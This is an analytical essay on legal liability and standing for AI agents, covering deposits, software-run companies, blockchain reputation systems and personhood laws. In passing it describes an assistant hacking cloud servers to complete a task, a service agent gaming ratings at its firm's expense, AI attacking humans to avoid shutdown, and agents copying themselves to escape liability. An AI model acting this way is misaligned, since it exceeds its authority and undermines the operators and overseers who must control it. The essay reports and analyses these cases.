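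Agents make it easy to hold a person responsible for a decision they lacked the information to check. Suppose the practice had asked a junior employee to approve 200 payments a day on a screen that showed each account number but not where the number came from. The employee would have approved the $100,000 payment, and the employee's name would be the only one in the log.

### How people assign blame in experiments

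Controlled experiments support part of Elish's account. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about faulty automation.

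The result also limits what Elish's cases can prove. Participants took the facts into account, blaming the machine more than the human when the machine alone made the error. The bias toward blaming the human appeared when the human had also done something wrong, which is common in real accidents.

Blame may shift again when an AI seems more like a person. In three studies published in December 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people who saw a more human-like mind in an AI blamed it more for a moral wrong. The company involved received less blame when participants ranked the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. A poll that asks who was most to blame may therefore understate how much people blame the company. A firm that markets its agent as a colleague with a name and a personality could benefit after an accident if people shift blame to the agent.

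These participants judged short stories in which they knew who had made each error. After a real accident with a persistent agent, people often have to guess, and they may know only the operator's name.

### Meaningful human control and an old instruction

Philosophers and campaigners developed the idea of "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. It requires a human to be more than nominally in charge. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but doesn't control much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions for it.

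- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would change too.
- Tracing: at least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

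Tracking requires more than good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. An agent that pays the right accounts only because no supplier has changed banks is reliable in the same limited way.

The employee who told the bookkeeping agent to pay one supplier's invoices on arrival had left the practice months before the bad payment. An old instruction can still meet the tracking condition, since everyone at the practice may still agree with it. Whether it does depends on what the agent would do if they stopped agreeing. For example, the client might complain about faulty goods after the employee leaves, and a partner might promise to withhold payment. If the agent would pay the next invoice anyway, it is responding to the reasons of someone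 who has left, but it comes closer to meeting the condition if it would notice the partner's message and ask whether to pay.

Tracing is harder to satisfy. The former employee understood the instruction but no longer has any say over it. The partner accepts responsibility for the practice's payments but believes the agent compares account numbers with invoices. The builder knows condensed notes can contain errors but assumes accountants check them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case in which a weapon's programmers understand its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what it can do. They say this is arguably a responsibility gap.

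Much depends on the words "in a position to understand". If the builder's manual explained the problem and the partner never opened it, the partner was in a position to understand and deserves some blame. If the builder knew about the problem and kept quiet, the builder deserves most of the blame. A gap remains only if neither could reasonably have found out. On this view, many apparent gaps come from how people organise the work and are preventable.

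For persistent agents, the practice could give every standing instruction a named owner and an end date. If the owner left, the instruction would lapse unless someone else took it over. The new owner should see what the agent has done under the instruction, which notes it relies on and how much money it can move, and should be able to stop it. The number of instructions also has to be manageable, because a partner who must renew 300 in an afternoon will sign without reading them and then take the blame for payments that nobody at the practice controlled.

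## Making the agent itself pay: deposits, asset-holding entities and reputation

The client wants its $100,000 back whether or not anyone at the practice deserves blame. If the practice is insolvent and the creators owe nothing, only the agent that made the payment is left, and it has nothing a claimant could take. The money it moves belongs to the practice's clients, the passwords belong to the practice, and the software belongs to the firms that made it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) adds that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, or meaningfully imprison or fine it. Some proposals would therefore set money aside for an agent's victims. Others would put the agent in charge of a company that owns property, or give it a reputation it could lose.

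### A deposit tied to the agent

Under a deposit scheme, an agent could not start work until someone had deposited money with a bank or another third party. The deposit must be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can pay bills could otherwise spend it.

The money for a deposit has to come from a person or a firm. If the practice funds it, the practice loses the money when the agent makes a mistake, while a builder who funds it will add the cost to the price. An agent that sells services to strangers could build up a fund from its fees, but the fund would start empty, and the bookkeeping agent earns no fees.

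Someone also has to decide when to pay out. A court can hear both sides, but software is faster. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes one software arrangement, a proposed standard called ERC-8183. A customer pays for a task in advance, an agent does the work, and an evaluator named beforehand either releases the payment or refunds it. This suits tasks with a clear result. An evaluator could easily confirm that the $100,000 went to a stranger, but not whether an employee, a fraudster or the memory software had supplied the wrong number. The arrangement also protects only the agent's customers. Someone like Shambaugh, who never hired MJ Rathbun, would need a deposit that any injured person could claim against.

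Suppose the bookkeeping agent's deposit is $25,000. The client collects it and is still $75,000 short. If a bad update instead cost four clients $50,000 each, each would get $6,250 if they split the deposit equally, and three would get nothing if the first to claim took it all. A deposit of $120,000 would cover the largest payment the agent can make, but at 5% interest it would cost $6,000 a year, as much as a $500-a-month subscription. Compulsory insurance attached to the agent's identifier, like a car's insurance, would be cheaper because most agents cause no large loss in any one year, but it would have the same limits as other insurance for agents.

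The harder choice is whether the deposit should also limit what the operator owes. Roman law set such a limit through the peculium, a fund that a master could let a slave manage and trade with. Slaves could not own property, so the fund legally remained the master's. If the slave failed to pay a debt, the creditor could sue the master, but usually for no more than the fund's value minus what the slave owed the master. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots on this model.

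A Roman master was liable for the whole debt, rather than the limited amount, if he had ordered the deal or had put the slave in charge of a business. The practice resembles a master who put a slave in charge, because it gave its agent the job of paying bills. Wrongs such as property damage came under a different rule, which let the master either pay for the harm or hand over the slave. Handing over the bookkeeping agent would be pointless, because the client could rent an identical one for a few hundred dollars a month.

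A limit on liability is easier to justify when the claimant chose to deal with the agent. A Roman merchant could ask how large the fund was before giving credit, and a business can check an agent's deposit before signing a contract. Strangers have no chance to check, so for them the deposit should be only the first source of payment, with the operator still liable for the rest. Otherwise a practice could set a payment limit of $120,000, deposit $25,000 and leave other people to bear the difference.

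### A company that the agent controls

An agent can't own property, so Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested using a limited liability company (LLC), which can. An LLC is a common American form of business whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the steps.

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
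2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment and any rights in the software to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The law would still not recognise the agent as a person, but the company could hold a bank account, sign contracts and be sued, so a claimant would have a defendant with assets. The company would need a lawyer on retainer, because a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit can lose by default.

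The dispute is mainly about whether the company survives the fourth step. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that this is a default the operating agreement can change. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

Matt Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies, argues that courts would not accept this. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly lets an LLC exist without members for up to 180 days. That answer works for a temporary gap but is less convincing for a permanent one, since a court could reasonably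 treat the 180 days as time to find a new member rather than permission never to have one.

Bayern also describes a version that avoids the problem, in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, although no human is involved. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that the statutes permit a company with no members but accepts that this pair would work. A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In one of Bayern's examples, an LLC has 1,000 scattered members, any change needs the consent of 990, and 20 have been paid to vote no. Only one state would have to allow such a structure, because other states generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. No court appears to have ruled on any of these structures.

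LoPucki's main concern is misuse. A company run by software would have its greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime, because it would be harder to catch and "impossible to punish". It could copy itself, and the threat of arrest would not deter it. A founder could program it to harass opponents or manipulate share prices, and then leave. Most American states also registered companies without asking who controlled them, so the police could not find out from the state. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to name their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

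Much of this danger comes from anonymity, which criminals can already buy for a human-run company. Software control adds to the danger mainly when the founder has really given up control, because the police then can't stop the company by arresting the founder.

For most victims, the more common problem would be a company with too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a man. Its owner was a company with just two cabs, each carrying the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, and the injured man sued him personally. New York's highest court rejected the claim as presented, but let the man try again with evidence that Carlton had run the business as his own. The court held that people may form companies to limit their liability, and that if the compulsory insurance was too low, the legislature should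 raise it.

Someone could do the same with agents by putting each of ten bookkeeping agents in its own LLC with $5,000 in the bank. A client that hired one of these companies and lost $100,000 would recover only $5,000, and the other nine companies would keep operating. If the company had no human members, there would also be no owner like Carlton to sue. The client could try to sue the founder for setting up the agent carelessly, because an LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own negligence, but the claim would still be for a purely financial loss. A legislature could require every such company to hold a minimum sum or buy insurance. The victim's protection would then come from that requirement, which the legislature could impose without letting software run a company.

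### What a good name is worth

Damaging an agent's reputation does not compensate the victim. The threat of that damage could still prevent harm if the agent, or whoever profits from it, would lose more by cheating than it could gain.

Suppose customers pay an agent an extra $100 a month because it has a good name. Its owner values a dollar next month at 99 cents today, which is a monthly discount factor of 0.99. The extra income from next month onwards is then worth

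100 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 100 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = $9,900

If cheating destroys the agent's name for good, it costs the owner $9,900, so the owner of an agent holding $5,000 of customers' money does better if the agent stays honest. But if a new name costs $20 and earns the same trust at once, the owner gains $4,980 by taking the money and starting again.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When people can change names freely, the natural defence is to distrust every newcomer until they build up a record. If the agent needed a year to earn its extra $100 a month again, a fresh start would cost about $1,145, including the $20 fee. That is still too little to protect $5,000, and honest newcomers would also have to go through a year without that extra income. Friedman and Resnick considered charging for names, which keeps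 out people who can't pay. They also considered having a trusted body issue each person one free name that they could never replace, without revealing who the person was.

Gatta and colleagues build on this work and add a deposit that a cheating agent forfeits. In the example with instant new names, a deposit of more than $4,980 would remove the gain from cheating. With a year of distrust, about $3,860 would be enough. If tying up money costs 1% a month, a $4,980 deposit also costs an honest owner about $50 a month, half of what the good name brings in.

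Gatta and colleagues also point out that a good reputation increases the temptation to cheat, because customers trust the agent with more money. If the agent in the example came to hold $15,000, it would gain more by taking the money than by staying honest, even if it permanently lost a name worth $9,900. A customer who sees a long record of small, successful jobs should therefore be careful about offering a much larger one.

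### Agent reputations on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to give agents a public reputation. The proposed standard is meant to let agents find and deal with each other without existing trust. It has three registries and uses Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared public records that no single company controls.

| Registry | What it records | Who can add to it | Status in late 2026 |
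|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with a link to a file describing its services | Anyone who pays a small fee | In use |
| Reputation | Scores, with optional labels and links to evidence | Anyone except the agent's own registered owner and operators | In use |
| Validation | Independent checks of particular pieces of work | The checker the agent asks | Not officially released |

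A checker might repeat the agent's job, losing a deposit if its report is false, or verify a proof that the agent ran the software it claimed to run. Either check would give better evidence than customers' scores, but *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the developers withdrew the validation registry for further work.

The two working registries are large but contain little that a customer could rely on. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three blockchains had a valid description that listed any service. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

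Ratings were also cheap to fake. One perfect score, costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but the registry accepts extreme numbers, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. The standard warns users not to rely on a plain average and expects other services to filter the reviews, but Xiong and colleagues found no established system for judging reviewers.

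The rule against rating one's own agent does little, because an owner can pose as other people and post reviews from extra accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing these reviewers' ratings left 87% of the rated agents on one blockchain with none. A shared source doesn't prove a single owner, since one service may fund accounts for many customers. But many of the flagged groups also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another, which independent customers would be unlikely to do.

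More recent figures suggest the problem continues. At the start of December 2026, the data company ASPERN counted about 2.36 million registrations across more blockchains. Ten accounts had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

Owners can also buy a reputation that someone else earned. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and Singh notes that the ratings go with it. Such sales can be useful, because they give an owner who plans to retire a reason to maintain a good reputation. But a thief who expected to steal $30,000 by using the reputation could outbid an honest buyer, who would pay only about what it can earn, roughly $10,000 in the example above.

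Customers can check whether an agent has recently changed owner, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes such transfers. But a transfer doesn't prove a sale. Xiong and colleagues found one platform account that had registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to other accounts. An owner could also sell an agent without a transfer showing up at the time of sale, by holding its token in a company and selling the company.

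Several proposals would make reputations harder to fake. *Anduin* (2026) describes a scoring system in which manipulation through fake identities costs more as the market grows. Xiong and colleagues would require each rating to refer to a real payment, but an owner could still pay an agent from a second account and get the money back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would tie every agent to a verified human principal, so that many endorsements from one person's agents would count for nothing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator. The last two proposals are the most promising, because they stop an owner from escaping a bad record by registering again. They also give a victim someone to sue, which makes reputation less necessary as a penalty.

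### Whether a penalty deters the agent

Xu suggests that agents could offer their reputation as collateral, so that the penalty for failing to repay would be damage to that reputation. This would deter the software itself only if the agent had information about the penalty before acting, connected it with what it was about to do, and had a goal that the penalty would set back. The bookkeeping agent met none of these conditions. It had no evidence that 4417 was the wrong number, so a larger penalty would not have made it stop.

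Agents can respond to ratings when their memory includes a record of them. The refund-giving service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment did so, but it learned to pursue the score at the firm's expense, which suggests that reputation may work poorly as a penalty. A builder could also tell an agent in its instructions that it will lose its deposit if it makes mistakes. If the agent then checked payments more carefully, the instruction would have caused the change, and telling the agent to check payments might have worked as well without a deposit.

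The penalty is more likely to influence the people who own the agent. A practice that could lose $25,000 has a reason to lower the payment limit, pay for checks or choose a better agent, but only if it put up the money itself or will have to replace it. An owner with a hundred agents may treat an occasional lost deposit as a business expense, and one who can register a new agent for $20 may not mind losing the old one's name.

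A company with no human members has no owner for a fine to influence. Its software might weigh the fine against the expected gain if the founder gave it the goal of making a profit. Otherwise the fine would only take money from the company, and if the company were nearly insolvent, less would remain for the people it had harmed.

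## Whether an AI agent should have legal standing

Any deposit or company that might compensate an agent's victims legally belongs to someone other than the agent. Some lawyers would let the agent itself own property, make contracts and be sued. Opponents fear that this would mainly help the firms that make and run agents. Legislatures have long granted parts of legal personhood separately, though both sides often discuss it as a single status.

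### Personhood as a set of powers

Companies can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but they can't vote or marry. A child can own a house but usually can't make a binding contract to sell it. Under old English common law, a married woman could stand trial for a crime, although her husband controlled most of her property.

Leibo and colleagues build on this flexibility and propose deciding, for each AI system, which rights and duties it is useful to assign. For example, an agent might be liable for damage without having the right to vote.

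| | Company | Whanganui River | Ship in a maritime claim | AI agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Through human representatives | No | No |
| Make contracts | Yes | Through human representatives | No | No, though it can bind its operator |
| Sue | Yes | Through human representatives | No | No |
| Be sued | Yes | Through human representatives | A court can seize and sell it | No |
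| Protection for its own sake | No | Yes | No | No |

The ship and the river are weaker precedents than they look. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that a case "against" a ship gives the ship no standing. It lets a court decide who has a right to property when the owner is absent or unknown, as an American court once did with 422 casks of wine. The paper argues that the legal person in the river's case is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and that a parliament could abolish this organisation while the river remained.

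Alexander and colleagues also distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates because they are useful, from natural persons, such as humans, whom it recognises because of what they are. Recognition as a natural person brings basic rights such as freedom from slavery. An agent given standing so that victims could sue it would be a fictional person, while one given standing because it could suffer would be a natural person. Someone can consistently support the first kind of standing for AI agents and reject the second.

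### The rise and fall of "electronic persons"

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, set out much of the modern debate in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI couldn't pay for its mistakes, and Solum suggested that insurance could cover them. He then asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake, which he treated as a much harder question.

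In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider ways of handling damage by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. That October Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls such gestures publicity stunts, but they made the Parliament's idea seem less remote.

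In an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and was wrong to think that nobody could be liable unless robots had legal status. They also rejected each available model for that status. Robots treated as natural persons might claim human rights such as dignity and pay, while robots treated as companies would need humans to direct them.

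The Commission never proposed the new status. Its expert group on liability found in 2019 that legal personality for AI was unnecessary because existing persons could be held responsible for the harm. The Parliament itself agreed in October 2020, reasoning that harm from an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it. This reasoning works when that person can be found and can pay, which later supporters of standing doubt.

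### Someone to sue when no owner can be found

Leibo and colleagues would let a court treat an agent as the defendant when its owner has died or disappeared. The court could take the agent's operating funds and "arrest" its software, which would also stop a faulty agent from doing more harm.

They consider a simpler rule, that every agent must have a human or company as its owner or guardian, and find it insufficient. Owners die, and some hide behind shell companies. An owner who can be found may still escape liability by arguing that the agent's decision was unforeseeable. Switching off ownerless agents isn't always attractive either, because businesses might have come to rely on one to settle their disputes, and it could outlive its owner and still do that job well.

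But a victim in this position needs assets to seize, and the law can make them available without making the agent a legal person. In *The China* (1868), a ship collided with another while commanded by a pilot its owners were legally required to take on. The US Supreme Court let the victims recover from the ship, although the owners had done nothing wrong. A legislature could similarly let victims claim the money in an agent's account without letting the agent own anything, sign contracts or sue.

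Legal standing also wouldn't give an agent money to pay damages. Claimants can seize a ship because it is valuable and has to enter a port, but an ownerless agent might hold $40 and run on servers abroad. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it could also copy itself and continue under new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which dissolves to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

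Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture that would exclude ownerless agents. Nobody could register an agent without a clear owner. An agent that later lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired, and every participating service would then refuse it. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether lawmakers should ever recognise such an agent as a person. Their approach prevents more harm than a lawsuit would, but only at participating services, and it does nothing for someone the agent has already injured. A right to seize the agent's funds would give that person some remedy.

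The unforeseeability argument is about a flaw in the rules on owner liability, and lawmakers can fix it by changing those rules. Making the agent a second defendant would not help the victim of a careful, solvent operator, because the agent would have no money to pay damages.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which considers future AI systems that are highly capable and have goals of their own, some of which conflict with human goals. Humans might want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system might want to disable them first. The table shows illustrative payoffs for each side, with the humans' payoff listed first.

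| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans and AI systems could then trade. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff rises to 6, which is more than the 5 from attacking a peaceful partner. Without the right to sue, an AI system would have little reason to work for payment that humans could withhold. An AI system that owned property would also have something a court could take away. Salib and Goldstein expect less from a bare promise never to switch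 a system off, because humans would often gain by breaking it.

Even in this example, peace requires each side to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Peace also depends on the size of the gains. Trade worth 3 wouldn't prevent a surprise attack worth 10. A very capable system might gain a lot from an attack and little from human labour. It could still benefit from leaving some work to humans while it did what it was best at, but only if that benefit was worth more than the land and electricity the humans used.

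*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give advanced AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers in a trained model) and of the computing resources they need to exist. It adds that AI systems would value this ownership as protection from one another as well as from humans. Inalienable weights would complicate Leibo and colleagues' remedy, since a court couldn't permanently take away the software of an agent that kept causing harm.

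The argument has little force for today's agents, because an agent like the bookkeeping one has no plans that a salary would help it carry out. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) supports keeping the option of personhood open but accepts that today's large language models probably shouldn't have it. It also warns that property rights could help a rogue agent accumulate wealth and power, although a sufficiently capable one might manage that without them. Small trials with limited budgets would be a sensible way to test whether legal incentives change an agent's behaviour.

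### Protection for the agent's own sake

An agent might also deserve protection if it has interests, such as an interest in not suffering. Experts disagree about whether software could ever be conscious. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. These estimates are guesses about an unsettled scientific problem, but they are high enough to justify some preparation.

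Protection doesn't require standing, however. Cruelty laws protect animals even though the animals are property. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to order the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, because the remedy her lawyers sought was available only to humans. The zoo still had to obey the cruelty laws. A legislature could similarly forbid certain treatment of AI systems and leave enforcement to a public official. But officials may not enforce the law, and an animal or agent without standing can't bring a case through a representative.

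Lawmakers would also have to decide what they were protecting. It is unclear whether an operator who replaced a persistent agent's model but kept its memory would be ending a life, altering one or doing neither. A right to continue running could conflict with a victim's right to have a dangerous agent stopped. For these reasons, evidence that agents had interests would support rules on how they are treated well before it supported letting them own property or sue.

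### Liability shields, faceless defendants and copies

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant answered the European Parliament in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that the law can divide personhood into parts, but they see two dangers in giving any part to machines. Humans could use an artificial person to avoid liability, and the artificial person could violate other people's rights and no one could hold it to account.

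The collapse of the International Tin Council in 1985 shows how legal personality can shield those who create an entity from its debts. Governments had set up the council as a separate legal person to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors couldn't make the member states pay, because the debts were the council's own. Chesterman describes a similar risk with self-driving cars. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, but holding the car liable would be an "empty formality" if it owned nothing.

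Making an agent a legal person doesn't have to release the existing defendants from liability. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even though the employee is also a legal person. In England, operators currently escape vicarious liability for an agent's own failures partly because an agent is not a person, so making it one could widen their liability. In the tin case, a rule protected the members from the council's debts, but a legislature could give agents standing without adopting such a rule. Firms that run agents would have good reason to lobby for one, however, and Bryson and colleagues are right to expect that some would succeed.

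The second danger is harder to address. A court can fine an agent or cut off its access to computing, but the dispute about blame includes whether anything could count as punishing an agent. If the only aim is to prevent more harm, disabling the agent may be enough, and a court can already order the operator to do that.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) argued that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. He warned that people who suffer harm would have to confront "a faceless entity". According to the Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), one of the meeting's sponsors was the Future of Life Institute, which has also drafted a model state bill against AI personhood.

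His concern goes beyond compensation. Even if the operator compensated the bookkeeping client in full, the client might still want an explanation and an apology from someone who understood what had gone wrong. Joo's experiments on how people blame human-like AI give this concern some support. One reply is that companies are faceless too, so the law holds named directors responsible, and a statute could similarly require a named human for every agent with standing. That would work for the practice's agent but not for an ownerless one, which is the case that standing is supposed to solve.

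One political objection is that agents can be copied. AI Frontiers points out that if each agent could vote, one company could create an enormous number of voters. Supporters of private-law rights can reply that they aren't proposing votes, and that companies are legal persons but can't vote. But property can also bring political influence. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on elections. The court described companies partly as associations of citizens, which an agent isn't, so the ruling might not extend to agents. A legislature that let agents own property would be wise to ban their political spending explicitly and to expect a legal challenge to the ban.

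### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose a middle course in which the law would treat an AI agent as a "legal actor" that has duties, without making it a person that has rights. Developers would design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when a principal orders them to. The four are especially worried about "AI henchmen". A criminal or an abusive official usually needs other people's help, and some of those people will refuse, whereas an agent trained only to obey would comply.

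In IMDA's hypothetical case, a law-following assistant would have told Alice in the morning that it couldn't book her class, instead of hacking into the cloud provider's servers at midnight. The proposal would also make it easier to describe what went wrong when no human knew of a break-in, because a court could find that the agent had breached its own duty not to break in. A statute could then determine which human or company must pay.

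Without such a statute, the agent's duty would achieve little after an accident, because an agent with no property can't pay damages. The practical burden would fall on the developers who have to build agents that comply and the operators who choose them. The best argument for giving the agent a duty, instead of placing the duties directly on those people, is that it gives everyone a standard. A developer could test whether its agent does things that would be illegal for a human, without having to predict every method the agent might use.

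But it is often difficult to decide what is illegal. The bookkeeping agent can learn not to guess passwords, but it can't reliably tell whether a disputed invoice is fraudulent, because that depends on what the supplier knew. An agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be of little use. An agent that works across borders may be required to keep a record in one country and delete it in another. Some governments' laws are also unjust, and an agent that followed all of them would make repression easier. Limiting the duties to serious and widely shared prohibitions, such as those on violence, theft and hacking, avoids many of these problems but leaves out much of the law that matters to businesses.

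Giving AI agents legal duties but no rights has an ugly precedent in the American South before the Civil War, where enslaved people could be convicted of crimes although the law treated them as property and denied them most rights. The comparison doesn't apply if agents are only tools, but if they turned out to have interests, this arrangement would be much harder to defend.

### American laws against AI personhood

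Several American states have ruled out legal standing for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts such bills in twelve states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording. Four had become law by September 2026.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from legal personhood |
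| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" |

The earliest laws were mainly a reaction against rights for nature and animals. Idaho's section, as reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, protects the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars legal personhood for AI as well as for bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, so Utah also couldn't make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui.

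Tennessee's law is only about machines. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, dates it to 28 April 2026. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the law, including that companies had appointed robots as chief executives and that candidates had tried to run chatbots for public office.

Utah's statute may also cover the middle course of giving an agent a few duties but no rights. It defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person (Utah Legislature, 2024), and a court would have to decide whether a few duties alone meet that definition. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, challenges the statute as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). According to The Regulatory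 Review, the challenge concerns the separation of powers, because the statute limits what courts may recognise. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Newer bills go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", and a Missouri bill would call AI systems "non-sentient entities". According to AI Frontiers, bills of this kind in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to pass its own bill, whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing that AI should be neither a person nor a shield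 from criminal liability.

Opposition to legal personhood for AI extends well beyond state legislatures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes personhood and, in a separate clause, the use of AI as a liability shield. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

A ban on personhood stops a company from naming its agent as the legally responsible party, but American courts were unlikely to accept that argument anyway. The ban doesn't help the bookkeeping client prove carelessness or recover a purely financial loss. California's section 1714.46 addresses the shifting of blame more directly, because it stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy and leaves personhood open.

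Critics object that the bans on AI personhood have no expiry date. The Regulatory Review proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. Its claim that each law closes the question permanently is overstated, since a later legislature can repeal the law. As AI Frontiers notes, the bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood before legislatures do. That seems reasonable, because legislatures should decide which powers an agent has and who must insure it. Declaring that no AI system is conscious is harder to justify, since a vote can't settle a scientific question and the declaration isn't needed to keep companies liable.

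### AI authors and inventors

Courts have mostly considered legal standing for AI through applications by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist. He asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture with his AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, noting that the Copyright Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life and provides for the author's heirs and signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. The court added that people can still claim copyright in work they make with the help of AI.

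Thaler named another system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023 and rejected Thaler's argument that he owned any invention DABUS made because he owned DABUS, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year.

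These rulings interpret the words of particular statutes, so they don't decide whether a legislature could give an agent property or duties. In 2021, South Africa, which doesn't examine patent applications in depth, granted Thaler a patent that names DABUS as the inventor.
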